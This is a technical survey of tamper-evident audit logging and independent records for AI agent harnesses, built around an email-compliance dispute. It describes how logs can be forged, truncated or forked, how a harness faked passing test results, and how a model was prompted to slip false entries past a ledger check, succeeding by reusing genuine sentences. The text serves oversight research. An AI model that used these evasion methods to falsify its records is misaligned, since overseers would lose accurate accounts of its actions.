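The approval field is the most useful one for the email dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that it include a cryptographic signature from the person who approved the action. The firm's log contained only a confirmation from a chat window, which the harness could have written by itself.

The recorder links entries in a hash chain and collects them into batches, typically of 100. It builds a Merkle tree over each batch and chains the batches together:

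*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

*M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, and *R*ₜ is the value recorded on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. If the operator deletes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches the remaining log.

Protecting the log adds little computing time or storage. In tests with 10,000 simulated events, plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the full system took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. Over a million tool calls, the difference is about 27 seconds of computing and 240 MB of storage. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. In a replay of 38 events from real runs of the coding harness SWE-agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. An agent usually waits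 far longer than this for a tool to respond, so speed isn't a good reason to leave the protection out.

The recorder encrypts the contents of each event under a separate key and builds its trees from hashes of them. An operator can therefore give an auditor the keys for three events out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. But the operator can also lose the contents or refuse to hand over the keys. The auditor could then prove that the event is in the log and read basic details such as the time and the name of the tool, but nothing more. This is still better than ordinary deletion, which an auditor might never notice.

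Ojewale's proposed audit trails cover a model from the choice of training data to individual requests in daily use. They also record human decisions, such as who approved a model for release and who waived a safety requirement. The software uses SHA-256 to hash each event together with the previous hash, starting from the fixed value "GENESIS". A verification program replays the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match. Ojewale gives no measurements of the overhead, but warns that a system in continuous use can generate millions of records, which auditors would need software to search and summarise.

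An operator can alter the trail and recompute every hash, or drop the last ten entries, and the chain will still pass a replay. Replaying the chain is therefore not enough to confirm that nobody has altered the trail or cut it short, although Ojewale says it is. Ojewale also suggests signatures and outside timestamps for "stronger deployments", but any external audit needs some kind of outside checkpoint.

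None of these techniques can verify that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, as Dai and colleagues showed with false but valid chains. A cryptographic log has four other weak points, even if every entry is true.

### Deleting the newest entries

A hash chain remains valid after its last entries are removed. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. With Merkle batches, they detected changes at all ten, because the sealed batch had already fixed the final entry's hash. An intruder who controls the machine could also delete the sealed batch, so this protection depends on a copy stored elsewhere.

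Schneier and Kelsey use a closing record to detect the removal of entries from the end of a log. The machine writes this record when it finishes a log and deletes its last key, and the trusted computer treats any log without a valid closing record as suspect. Hoang and colleagues instead keep a single running tag that combines the tags of all the entries so far. To remove the last ten entries, an intruder would have to take their tags out of the running tag, but the machine has already deleted the keys that produced them.

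A witness can catch a dishonest operator removing entries from a log by keeping a record of how many it contained. Certificate Transparency includes this number in every checkpoint. If a witness holds a checkpoint for 10,000 entries and the firm later presents a log of 9,990, the witness can show that entries are missing.

### Rewriting before the next checkpoint

Until the operator sends out a checkpoint, it can change everything it has written since the last one. More frequent checkpoints shorten this window, but each one costs money. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost for 100,000 entries, written at one per second, on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed typical fees.

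| Entries per checkpoint | Time available for rewriting | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An operator with many agents could put all their entries into one tree, and the checkpoint would be no larger.

How short the window needs to be depends on who might rewrite the log. In the email dispute, the firm has no reason to alter the log until someone complains, which could be days later, so one checkpoint a day would probably be enough. Software that alters entries automatically needs only milliseconds, so no practical schedule of checkpoints would stop it, and an auditor would have to treat it as a case of false entries.

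An operator can also lengthen the window by sending a checkpoint late and blaming a network fault. A blockchain doesn't alert anyone when a checkpoint fails to arrive, so somebody has to watch for gaps. Certificate Transparency limits the delay by setting a maximum time between the log operator's promise to add an entry and the checkpoint that includes it.

### Showing different logs to different auditors

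The firm could keep two logs, one with the March email and one without, and show the first to a journalist's lawyer and the second to a regulator. Each log would have valid hashes and signatures and would pass every consistency check against its own earlier checkpoints, so neither reader could discover the deception alone.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate log could do this. In their standard, they leave the solution to other work and tell users to treat each log as a trusted third party in the meantime. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten such forks. The hash chain and the Merkle batches detected none of them, but comparing the forked logs with the values on the blockchain exposed all ten.

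Readers can detect conflicting versions of the log by comparing checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach suggest that everyone who receives a checkpoint pass it on to several auditors, or that the operator publish each one where all auditors will see the same copy. They assume that at least one auditor is honest. Two signed checkpoints with different roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. Anyone can verify this proof, and auditors can find it without sharing any log contents.

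Witnesses can do the comparison in advance. Before countersigning a new checkpoint, each witness asks for a proof that it is consistent with the last one the witness signed, and it never signs two that conflict. If auditors accept only checkpoints signed by three of five witnesses, a firm with two conflicting logs needs six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse, so the firm can get both logs accepted only if at least one witness is corrupt.

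### Stolen signing keys

A signature shows only that the signer had the key. Someone who steals the operator's signing key in June can sign a false checkpoint and date it March. A dishonest operator can also disown a genuine checkpoint by claiming that a thief signed it, whether or not the key was ever stolen.

Changing keys often and deleting the old ones limits what someone who steals a key can forge. Trusted timestamps add protection: a timestamping authority receives a hash, adds the date and time, and signs the result with its own key. The thief can't get a March timestamp in June unless the authority cooperates or loses its key too. Crosby and Wallach mention a version that needs no second key, in which the operator prints its latest hash in a newspaper at regular intervals. A forger would then have to replace every copy of the newspaper, including those in libraries.

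Witnesses also help here. If a witness has stored the real March checkpoint, the thief's version conflicts with it. The operator also can't easily disown a checkpoint that it sent to three witnesses at the time.

Schneier and Kelsey proposed a similar scheme for machines that don't trust one another. Each machine periodically sends its current hash-chain value to another machine, which records it in its own log. An intruder who takes over one machine then can't change its earlier entries without contradicting the other machines' logs. AI companies could also exchange hash-chain values, and competitors would have little reason to help each other cheat.

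### What a public blockchain adds

Witnesses, timestamping authorities and public blockchains all keep a checkpoint outside the operator's control. They differ in whom the auditor must trust and what the parties must agree on beforehand.

| Where the checkpoint goes | What the auditor relies on | What the parties settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The operator signs it and delivers it | The operator's signing key | Which key is genuine |
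| A timestamping authority | The authority's honesty and its key | Which authority to use |
| Several witnesses | Enough of them being honest | Who they are, and how many must sign |
| A public blockchain | The chain continuing to run | Which account belongs to the operator |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only option that doesn't require the parties to agree on an intermediary. They have in mind disputes that the organisations involved never expected, for example when one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent and the result causes harm. Neither side would accept the other's server as neutral, and by then it is too late to appoint a witness. A blockchain record also survives if the operator goes out of business, and there is no small group of people for the operator to bribe or a government to pressure.

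Auditors still have to agree on which blockchain account belongs to the operator. An operator with two accounts could post a different log under each and show each auditor only one. To prevent this, the design has the operator publish its account in a signed document, but all the auditors then have to see the same document.

For most audits of AI companies, a few independent witnesses would probably work as well as a blockchain. The regulator and the operator know each other before anything goes wrong, so they can choose the witnesses in advance. Witnesses can check consistency before they sign and report late checkpoints, while a blockchain only stores what it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that timestamps or a shared transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. They did not test their system against these alternatives, so its practical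 advantage over them is unproven.

But an operator could afford to use both, at about $2 a day for an agent that writes one entry per second. The blockchain would then be a backup in case the witnesses lost their records or the auditor stopped trusting them.

### Assumption summary

The harness must record each entry accurately, and at least one party that holds the checkpoints must be honest. Where auditors require signatures from several witnesses, enough of the witnesses must be honest that the operator can't get the signatures it needs for a second version of the log. Whoever stores the log doesn't have to be honest, but an auditor must compare the log with the checkpoints.

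The operator can hide changes to the log by colluding with everyone who holds its checkpoints, or with enough witnesses to get a false checkpoint signed. It can also hide them alone if no one else holds the checkpoints.

Cryptography cannot detect events that the harness omitted or logged incorrectly in the first place, or changes that the operator made before the next checkpoint.

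## A second party writes its own record

Checkpoints can show that nobody has changed a log since an outsider received its hash, but not that the harness recorded every email. To test that, an auditor needs another record of the same events. A *second writer* is a party outside the harness's control that keeps one.

### The case for a second record

Several papers from 2026 argue that a log becomes evidence only when someone other than its subject also kept a record. Dai and colleagues took the word "hearsay" from the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove it. Their paper concludes that "what makes a record evidence is a second writer, not a better reader." *Notarized Agents* (2026) finds the same principle in accounting, journalism and science, where records are trusted if the person who made them was present but independent. An agent's log usually fails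 that test because the agent's own harness writes it.

To test whether a company's books are complete, financial auditors start from an outside source, such as a confirmation from a supplier, and look for the matching entry in the books. Zhao points out that an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default, so the auditor has no outside source to start from.

A second record is useful even when everyone is honest. Dai and colleagues noticed the tool calls missing from SWE-agent's logs only because they had kept another record of the same runs. A second record also makes lying harder, because the two have to match on every time, recipient and attachment.

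This position is a little too strong. A self-written log can be good evidence against its writer, since an operator has no obvious reason to invent a violation. In the email dispute, the firm's own log shows only a chat confirmation for the message to the press, and an auditor can reasonably believe that the firm had no stronger confirmation. Auditors need a second source mostly for entries that favor the operator.

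### Who could keep it

A harness has to call a model and act on something outside itself. The calls and actions both leave traces on machines that other people may control.

| Second writer | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | Everything that passes through it, with times and destinations | Actions that take another route, and whether anyone approved them |
| Authorization server | Which permissions it issued, when, and who approved them | Whether the agent used a permission or acted without one |
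| Tool or service provider | The requests that reach its own service | Everything the agent does elsewhere |
| Model provider | The prompts it receives and the replies it returns | What the harness did with a reply |
| Cloud provider | Computing use, and possibly the programs that run | Most of the meaning of what it sees |

A gateway provides the most complete record of a given kind of action if every such action has to pass through it. The firm's mail gateway also computes a hash of each attachment it delivers. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that the file that left the firm was the one somebody approved, so the gateway doesn't need to keep a copy.

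The authorization server is the best source for approvals, since a confirmation in the chat window comes from the harness itself.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a related service called AgentBound, which checks each action against a policy. The agent signs a receipt for the action it wants to take. The service then countersigns the receipt, the agent's signature and the decision. Anyone with the policy can later rerun the check. The service creates the receipt when it finishes the check, so a receipt alone is better evidence of the decision than of what happened afterwards.

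*Notarized Agents* proposes that the services an agent contacts keep the record. Each service signs a receipt for what it received and sends the receipt to a log. The agent's owner can then reconstruct what the agent did by collecting the receipts, checking the signatures against a registry of services, and decrypting the contents. The agent can't suppress the receipts because the services write them, but the scheme covers only services that take part.

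Many services already have reasons to keep such records. Chan and colleagues note that tool providers can study logs to improve their interfaces and prevent abuse. They also note that an agent can bypass the interface built for agents and use a website as a person would, so the site's log would show an ordinary visitor. A site could require proof of identity for risky actions, although an agent might steal or forge the documents.

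The model provider has the fullest view of what the agent was told and what it proposed to do. But if the model's reply contains a claim that it sent an email, the provider can't confirm from the reply that the email was sent. A bigger problem arises when an AI company runs its own models as agents internally. The company is then its own model provider, so the provider's record no longer comes from a second party.

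A cloud provider can notice a large deployment of agents from the computing power it uses, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but a single email would not stand out. The provider could see more if it also ran the *sandbox*, the closed environment in which an agent's programs run. *A Case for the Accountable Cloud* (Haeberlen, 2009) points out that when a hosted service fails, the customer and the provider can struggle to tell which of them caused the problem. The provider's log might settle that question, but the provider has an interest in the answer. Chan and colleagues also raise a privacy concern, because a handful of companies dominate cloud computing and would be monitoring much of society if they monitored all their users.

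Independence is therefore a matter of degree. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses the word "verified" say who checked, what evidence the checker used, how separate the checker was from the agent, and when the checking stopped. If full independence is impossible, it recommends stating which assumptions the checker and the agent share. In the email dispute, the firm's IT and identity teams are separate from the people who run the agent, but they all work for the same employer. An auditor who suspects one careless team could rely on the IT and identity teams' records, but one who suspects the firm's management would want a record from an outside mail provider.

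### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

The firm's statement that a person approves every external email is too vague to check. Zhao calls a claim *auditable* only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email goes out. One permission can cover several documents for the same recipient, so each email doesn't need its own approval.

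This is narrower than what the firm said. It ignores emails without attachments, for instance. But it can be checked, and there are three possible verdicts:

- **Supported:** the records show every email the claim covers, and each one complied.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email broke the policy.
- **Undecidable:** anything else, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

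The firm gives the auditor a hash-chained, signed log from the agent, and the log passes verification. It records three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The gateway's log records four from the same account.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March, to an approved recipient | Names a permission | Approval seconds earlier for the same recipient and file | Delivered, same file | Complied |
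| 6 March, to the press | Chat confirmation, no permission | Log complete, no permission | Delivered, same file | Broke the policy |
| A third email | No permission named | Log for that hour lost | Delivered | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | No entry | No matching permission | Delivered | Undecidable |

The records of the 4 March email are an example of good evidence. Three separate programs recorded the email, and their records agree on the recipient and the attachment. The agent's log gives the permission number, so the auditor can look up the permission instead of guessing which one applied.

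The email to the press broke the policy, which is enough to contradict the claim about March. This finding depends on the authorization server's log being complete for the period when somebody could have approved the email, because permission might have been given during a gap in the log.

The third email has this problem because the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage. The permission is missing from every surviving record but may have existed. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the email.

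The fourth email appears in the gateway's record but not in the agent's log, so an auditor who read only the agent's log would miss it. The gateway records which account sent an email but not which program, so a person may have sent this one from the agent's account. The agent may also have sent it by a route its harness doesn't log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. Auditors can't reach a verdict until another record shows who sent it. The firm could avoid this problem in future by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

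Zhao constructed these records for teaching, and nobody has yet tested how reliably auditors reach the right verdict with this method.

### Why signatures can't support the claim but one email can refute it

Zhao proves that a self-written log can never support a claim that every action complied, however well the operator protects it. The proof compares two versions of the same month.

In the first version, the agent sends two emails, and both have valid permissions. In the second, it sends the same two emails and then a third with no permission, which the harness leaves out of the log. The agent's log is identical in both versions, and so are its hashes, signatures and any checkpoints a witness holds, because the software computes them from the log.

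An auditor who reads only this log must therefore reach the same verdict in both versions. "Undecidable" is the only verdict that isn't wrong in either, because "supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

The argument applies to a log of any length, not just one with two emails. Even if a log has a million entries and all of them comply, there could still have been a violation that month that nobody logged.

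Similarly, if the harness is the only program that records approvals, an auditor can't distinguish a month in which a person approved every email from one in which the harness wrote the confirmations itself.

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. Suppose the records establish that the agent sent an email covered by P-7, and a complete log from the authorization server has no permission for it. That email broke the policy. Since the claim is about every such email in March, this one violation refutes it, however many other entries are missing.

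The proof assumes that the gateway and the authorization server accurately record what passes through them, that the operator's agent team can't alter those records, and that the agent's log may omit actions but never includes ones that did not happen. The last assumption matters for the press email because the gateway can't distinguish the agent from a person using its account, so the proof relies on the agent's own entry to identify the sender. A faulty harness could conceivably create a false entry, although it would be strange for an operator to do so on purpose.

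A second record is necessary for support, but it may not be enough. The auditor would also have to match every March delivery at the gateway to a permission and have a reason to believe that no email could leave the firm another way.

### Can a careful reader manage without a second record?

In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues tested whether a skilled reader could spot a false log from its contents alone. They also tested the alternative of keeping a second record.

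The paper first surveys sixteen frameworks already in use, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing designed for the purpose. The other three each kept a log that their own software added to but never rewrote, and one of these logs had a checksum. An AI model classified the frameworks, quoting source code for each judgement, and a second model from another company also found none that passed. The survey excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

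For the reading test, the researchers ran five coding harnesses twice on each of 14 programming tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 choosing the actions. They showed the logs from these 140 runs to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers also gave each model two records they had produced themselves, the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code by the end.

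With the logs, the models correctly identified the fault that the agent had been working on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words. Each model had to quote the passages supporting its answers, and a program labelled each passage by who wrote it. Only 69%, 41% and 48% of the passages came from other sources, and the models' estimates were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points too high.

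Next, the researchers altered 115 of the logs in one place each, by removing an entry, changing one or inserting a false one. The changes were subtle enough that Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The readers saw one copy at a time.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
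|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the fewest false alarms of any reader, but it missed half the alterations. Gemini found more of them, largely because it flagged so much overall.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a problem if tampering is rare. If 100 of an auditor's 10,000 logs had been altered, a reader with Claude Sonnet 5's rates would give 49 correct warnings and 495 false ones, and would miss the other 51 altered logs. The warnings might help the auditor decide which logs to examine first, but they wouldn't prove that a log had been altered.

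The readers had most trouble with omissions. Dai and colleagues had earlier made the coding harness aider write 28 false logs, all with hash chains that verified. They went back to aider and this time asked two of the models directly whether each log was a faithful account. Neither model could tell logs with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, while DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones.

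The models did better with the other 14 logs, in which the harness had added a false claim that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 and DeepSeek flagged 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the false claim as the agent's own report every time. An auditor who doesn't ask about tampering may therefore get a confident summary of a false log.

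Better models will presumably catch more of the clumsy edits, but a harness can omit an entry without leaving any inconsistency in the log for a reader to find.

### A ledger outside the harness

The alternative was a second record, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger. Separate programs outside the harness write it, at the two places a harness can't avoid:

- Between the harness and the model, a program passes messages back and forth and records every request and reply.
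- In the sandbox, another program records every process that starts and every file that changes. For some tests it also recorded *exit codes*, the numbers that programs return when they finish to show whether they succeeded.

The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest entry. Another small program copies the harness's log as the harness writes it, so any later edit to the log will make it differ from the copy.

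To compare the log with the ledger, the software divides the log into units, such as a piece of text from the model, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output. A search called the *query* then looks for omissions, which are units in the ledger that are missing from the log. The *reverse check* looks for invented or rewritten entries, which are units in the log that are missing from the ledger. The comparison doesn't require a model or person to judge whether anything looks suspicious.

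Each harness has its own log format, and each format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code to divide it into units. Most formats also need *exemptions* for text that the harness itself legitimately writes and never sends to the model. The rest of the system is about 230 lines.

### How well the comparison worked

The researchers ran a series of tests, each closer than the last to the situation of an auditor reading an unfamiliar log for the first time. New sets of runs used DeepSeek V4 Pro and then GPT-5.5 to choose the actions.

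| Logs tested | Alterations found | Clean logs flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| False logs written by aider | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the DeepSeek test, the comparison found 38 of 43 invented entries, all 28 rewritten entries and 43 of 44 omissions. But it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs, about a third, when it used only the exemptions that the researchers had fixed beforehand. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool's output goes into the log when a run ends, but the harness has no further reason to send it to the model, so it is missing from the second party's record. The researchers had an exemption for this in one log format and later extended it to two others. With all the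 later exemptions, the comparison flagged only one clean log, but that result is overly favorable because the researchers had already seen the logs.

They therefore fixed every rule and exemption before the first GPT-5.5 run. On the 84 clean logs from those runs, the reverse check raised no false alarms. The query correctly flagged 15 of these logs because SWE-agent had dropped some of the model's tool calls. Of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 sent through SWE-agent, 37 were missing from the saved logs.

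A check that never raises false alarms might be too lenient. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean logs with the ledger from a different task, and the reverse check flagged all of them.

The GPT-5.5 results are the best evidence that this kind of comparison is practical, but they show only that the rules carry over to another model. The researchers had already adjusted those rules to each harness's log format. An auditor working with a new harness would have to write new rules and might at first get false alarms at something like the DeepSeek rate.

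The result for the last two harnesses also needed a correction. The original scoring program found only three of eight omissions because it could not read the database that one of the harnesses, opencode, uses for its logs. Once the researchers decoded the database, the query found all eight, and the table uses the corrected count.

### Attempts to fool the ledger

Dai and colleagues then gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the relevant parts of the ledger, and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 logs without being caught. It wrote new text in 65 attempts, and the reverse check caught all 65. In the other 35, it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, and all 35 passed. The reverse check only determines whether something appears in the ledger, so a true statement such as "the tests passed" would still get through if it were moved to a point in the run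 where it was no longer true.

After the first 50 attempts, the researchers tightened the rule, roughly so that each ledger entry could count as evidence for only one log entry. They told the attacking model about the change, and it failed in all 50 attempts of the second round. But the stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from cline, one of the harnesses, that the original rule had passed.

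A harness can also give the model false results. In another experiment, the researchers made a harness replace the output of a failing test with a passing result before it reached the model or the log. The record of messages between the harness and the model therefore contained the same false result as the log, but the sandbox had recorded the test's exit code, which showed that it had failed. The harness replaced results in 11 of the 14 runs, since the other three had no failing result to replace, and the exit codes revealed all 11 cases. They raised no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering. This is a good reason to keep both records, since the message record shows what the harness and the model sent each other and the sandbox record shows what the programs did.

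An attacker could get around the ledger if the harness could reach the model another way or write its own ledger entries. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers blocked both routes by limiting the harness's network access to the recording program and having the database accept ledger entries only from the authorized writer. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

### What if the operator rewrites the ledger?

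Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the sandbox is honest. In an external audit, this would normally be the operator, whose claim the auditor is testing. A ledger that the operator runs can expose a faulty or hijacked harness, but a dishonest operator could change the ledger and the log together.

The researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. The query and the reverse check also gave the same results on the provider's copies. An auditor could therefore get the record of the model's messages directly from the provider, without having to trust the operator's ledger for that part.

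This worked less well for cline and opencode, which receive the model's replies in a continuous stream. The provider returned copies of only 192 of cline's 268 calls (72%) and 234 of opencode's 316 (74%). All the copies it returned matched. For the remaining calls, the auditor would have only the operator's record.

The provider's records may also be gone by the time an auditor needs them. The researchers fetched their 708 copies within 24 hours, but an auditor may arrive months later. Some business customers also buy model access on the condition that the provider keeps no logs. An operator that wants its provider to keep a second record would have to arrange for it to retain the calls, or at least hashes of them.

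The provider has no record of the processes in the sandbox, so an operator could still falsify exit codes. To prevent this, a separate party such as a cloud provider would have to run the sandbox.

### Costs and limits of the ledger

The ledger and one copy of the log need only 1.08 times as much space as the log alone. The researchers' software used 2.78 times as much, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the software kept each version. The program that records messages to and from the model added about a millisecond to each call.

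The comparison with the ledger also has gaps. The reverse check ignores the prompts that a harness writes, because there is no independent record of what they should contain. The last tool output of a run reaches the ledger only as an exit code, so the comparison missed a test result that the researchers had changed from "failed" to "passed" at the end of a log. One harness stores long outputs in shortened form, so the rules exempt them, and the comparison missed another false test result because of that exemption.

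The study covers five harnesses and one operator, the researchers themselves. Every run was a coding task that lasted no more than seven minutes. Agents that work for days tend to summarise their own history, start other agents and use many services at once. Their logs would probably need more exemptions, and nobody has measured how many alterations the comparison would then miss.

On the original 140 runs, the models named the fault about as often with the ledger as without it, and most of what they quoted from the ledger was still the agent's own words. The researchers did not ask the models to use the ledger to look for alterations. The benefit in these tests came from comparing the two records mechanically.

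### Machines that keep records of each other

The ledger relies on a trusted party to run it. Two older systems avoided this by having the sender and receiver of each message keep evidence about each other.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed the first for networks of computers that belong to different organisations. Every message leaves evidence on both sides:

1. The sender adds the message to its own log and attaches a signed hash of that log.
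2. The recipient checks the signature and adds the message to its own log, along with the sender's signed hash.
3. The recipient sends back an acknowledgement with a signed hash of its log.

Each computer then holds a checkpoint of the other's log, so neither can later delete the message unnoticed. The recipient can't invent a message, because it would need the sender's signature.

A few other computers check each machine. They regularly fetch its log and feed the recorded inputs into a correct copy of the software. If the copy's outputs differ from those in the log, the machine has broken the rules, and anyone can verify the evidence. The checkers also collect the signed hashes that other machines have received from it, which exposes a machine that keeps two versions of its log.

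Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate this with a server that has 10 units of storage to share. If it grants 8 units to one computer and 5 to another, each computer gets a reply that looks normal. Only someone with both records can tell that the server has granted 13 units.

The system can prove that a machine did something wrong, but it can only flag a machine that fails to answer as suspect, because a slow network looks the same from outside. This resembles the difference between Zhao's verdicts of "contradicted" and "undecidable". The system also can't expose a violation that no honest machine observes. If one faulty machine sends an improper message to another and the recipient conceals the message, the violation may never be detected.

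Catching every observable fault requires each machine, or at least one of its checkers, to be honest. It also requires a number of messages that grows with the square of the number of machines, which limits the network to a few hundred machines. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault makes much larger networks possible.

PeerReview has to be built into each application. Three years later, *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues) removed that requirement by recording a whole simulated computer. A customer can rent a machine, keep the signed hashes that arrive with its messages, and later ask for its log. The customer then replays the log on a trusted copy of the same software. If the provider has modified the software in a way that affects its messages, the replay won't match the log.

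The researchers tried this on the computer game Counterstrike, where players have an obvious reason to modify their software. The system could detect all 26 cheats they downloaded from the internet, without information about how any of them worked. The game's frame rate fell by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames per second, and each player's log grew by about 148 MB an hour. Auditors of long-running programs can save time by replaying only selected segments, but a fault in a segment they skip could change the machine's later behaviour without showing up in the segments they check.

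Neither system was designed for AI, and both depend on software that gives the same output for the same input. A language model's replies generally vary between runs. But a harness that calls a model over a network receives those replies as inputs, so an auditor might be able to replay the harness with the recorded replies and check whether it produces the same tool calls and the same log. The auditor would need an exact copy of the harness the operator was supposed to be running, and a copy of the model's replies from someone other than the operator.

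### Assumption summary

The second writer must be honest and accurately record what passes through it. Whoever delivers its record to the auditor must also be honest, unless the auditor collects it directly. The auditor doesn't have to trust the operator or its harness, as long as they can't alter the second record or act without creating an entry in it.

The operator can defeat this arrangement by colluding with the second writer. If both writers belong to the same company, its management may be able to change both records without outside help.

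A failure goes unrecorded if the action bypasses every logged path. For example, if the firm's agent uploads a document through a personal webmail account, the upload doesn't pass through the mail gateway, and the harness may not log it. The records also can't show whether the person who approved an email understood it.

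## Events are reported to an outside body as they happen

In the email dispute, the gateway recorded the message to the press on 6 March, but nobody outside the firm saw that record until months later. Under live reporting, the operator sends an outside body records of what its systems do, either continuously or in batches after a short delay. The outside body then has its own copy long before an audit starts.

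### The case for live reporting

Once an outside body has received a record, the operator can't rewrite that copy. A checkpoint also exposes edits, but if the operator deletes its log, the auditor has only a hash. If the outside body has the full record, the auditor can still read it.

An outside body can also act before harm spreads. Suppose the firm's agent began emailing a confidential file to the press every ten minutes. A monitoring firm that noticed the first email within five minutes could have the account suspended before the second. An auditor who arrived a month later would find more than 4,000 emails. Live reporting wouldn't stop the first email, because the report and the email go out together. To stop it, the gateway would have to hold each message until the outside body replied.

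Some problems are visible only in the combined records of several operators. Chan and colleagues give the examples of agents colluding to set high prices and many agents moving money at once, which could crash a market. Each operator's log might look normal, but a body that receives records from all of them could raise an alarm when prices set by different companies' agents start to move together.

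With live reporting, the operator usually still writes the record it sends, whereas a second writer would keep a separate one. If the harness leaves an email out of the log, the outside copy omits it too. An operator could have both live reports and a second writer by having an independently run mail gateway, rather than the harness, report each email.

### What to send, to whom and how fast

An operator can send the full content of every event, selected events, or only alerts. Full content lets the outside body look for problems that nobody expected. A selection might cover external emails, changes to permissions and payments above a set amount. Chan and colleagues also suggest flagging agents that use a lot of computing power or run many other agents, because their failures would do more damage. Alerts take few resources to send and reveal little, but they depend on the operator's software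 to detect suspicious events, so the outside body isn't told about violations that the software misses.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest regular streams of aggregated data, like those that payment companies send to the UK's Office for National Statistics. Such a stream might show how heavily each industry uses a model, so a government could notice if hospitals or banks were becoming dependent on one system. It wouldn't show whether a person approved a particular email.

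How quickly events need to be reported depends on how quickly the harm can happen. Copying a terabyte of model files over a one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours, so a report every ten minutes would leave time to interrupt it. An agent could send thousands of emails in ten minutes, so a monitor meant to stop that needs each record within seconds. For an audit months later, a daily batch is enough, provided the operator has no reason to alter the records before the batch is sent.

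The recipient could be a regulator, which can compel an operator to send records and penalize it if it doesn't, but would need enough skilled staff to read them. It could also be a contracted monitoring firm, which could hire specialists and watch around the clock. However, Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be low quality without the right incentives.

A third option is a sealed deposit. The operator encrypts its records and sends them to a third party, and nobody opens them unless there is an incident. This protects confidential material but can't prevent harm. An operator with the only key can refuse to hand it over, and a deposit holder with the key can read the records early. If the key were split between the deposit holder and a regulator, neither could open the deposit alone. The operator could also deposit garbled or empty files for years before anyone finds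 out, so the parties should agree to open a small random sample regularly.

Finally, the outside body may be able only to observe the system, or also to halt it. An observer has to contact the operator and wait for it to act, and OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an agent that its own monitor had flagged. A body that can halt the system avoids this wait, but its false alarms would interrupt legitimate work, and an attacker who broke into it could halt the AI systems of every company it monitors. It would be safer to let the outside body hold a single action until the operator confirms that the user approved it. Chan and colleagues compare this to a bank suspending an account when it suspects fraud.

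### How to notice a missing message

Networks sometimes lose messages, and an operator could drop one deliberately and blame the network. The usual protection is to give each event a *sequence number*, which goes up by one each time. The sender also regularly transmits a "still running" message, often called a heartbeat, that includes the latest number.

Suppose the firm's agent takes ten actions in an hour, and the seventh is the email to the press.

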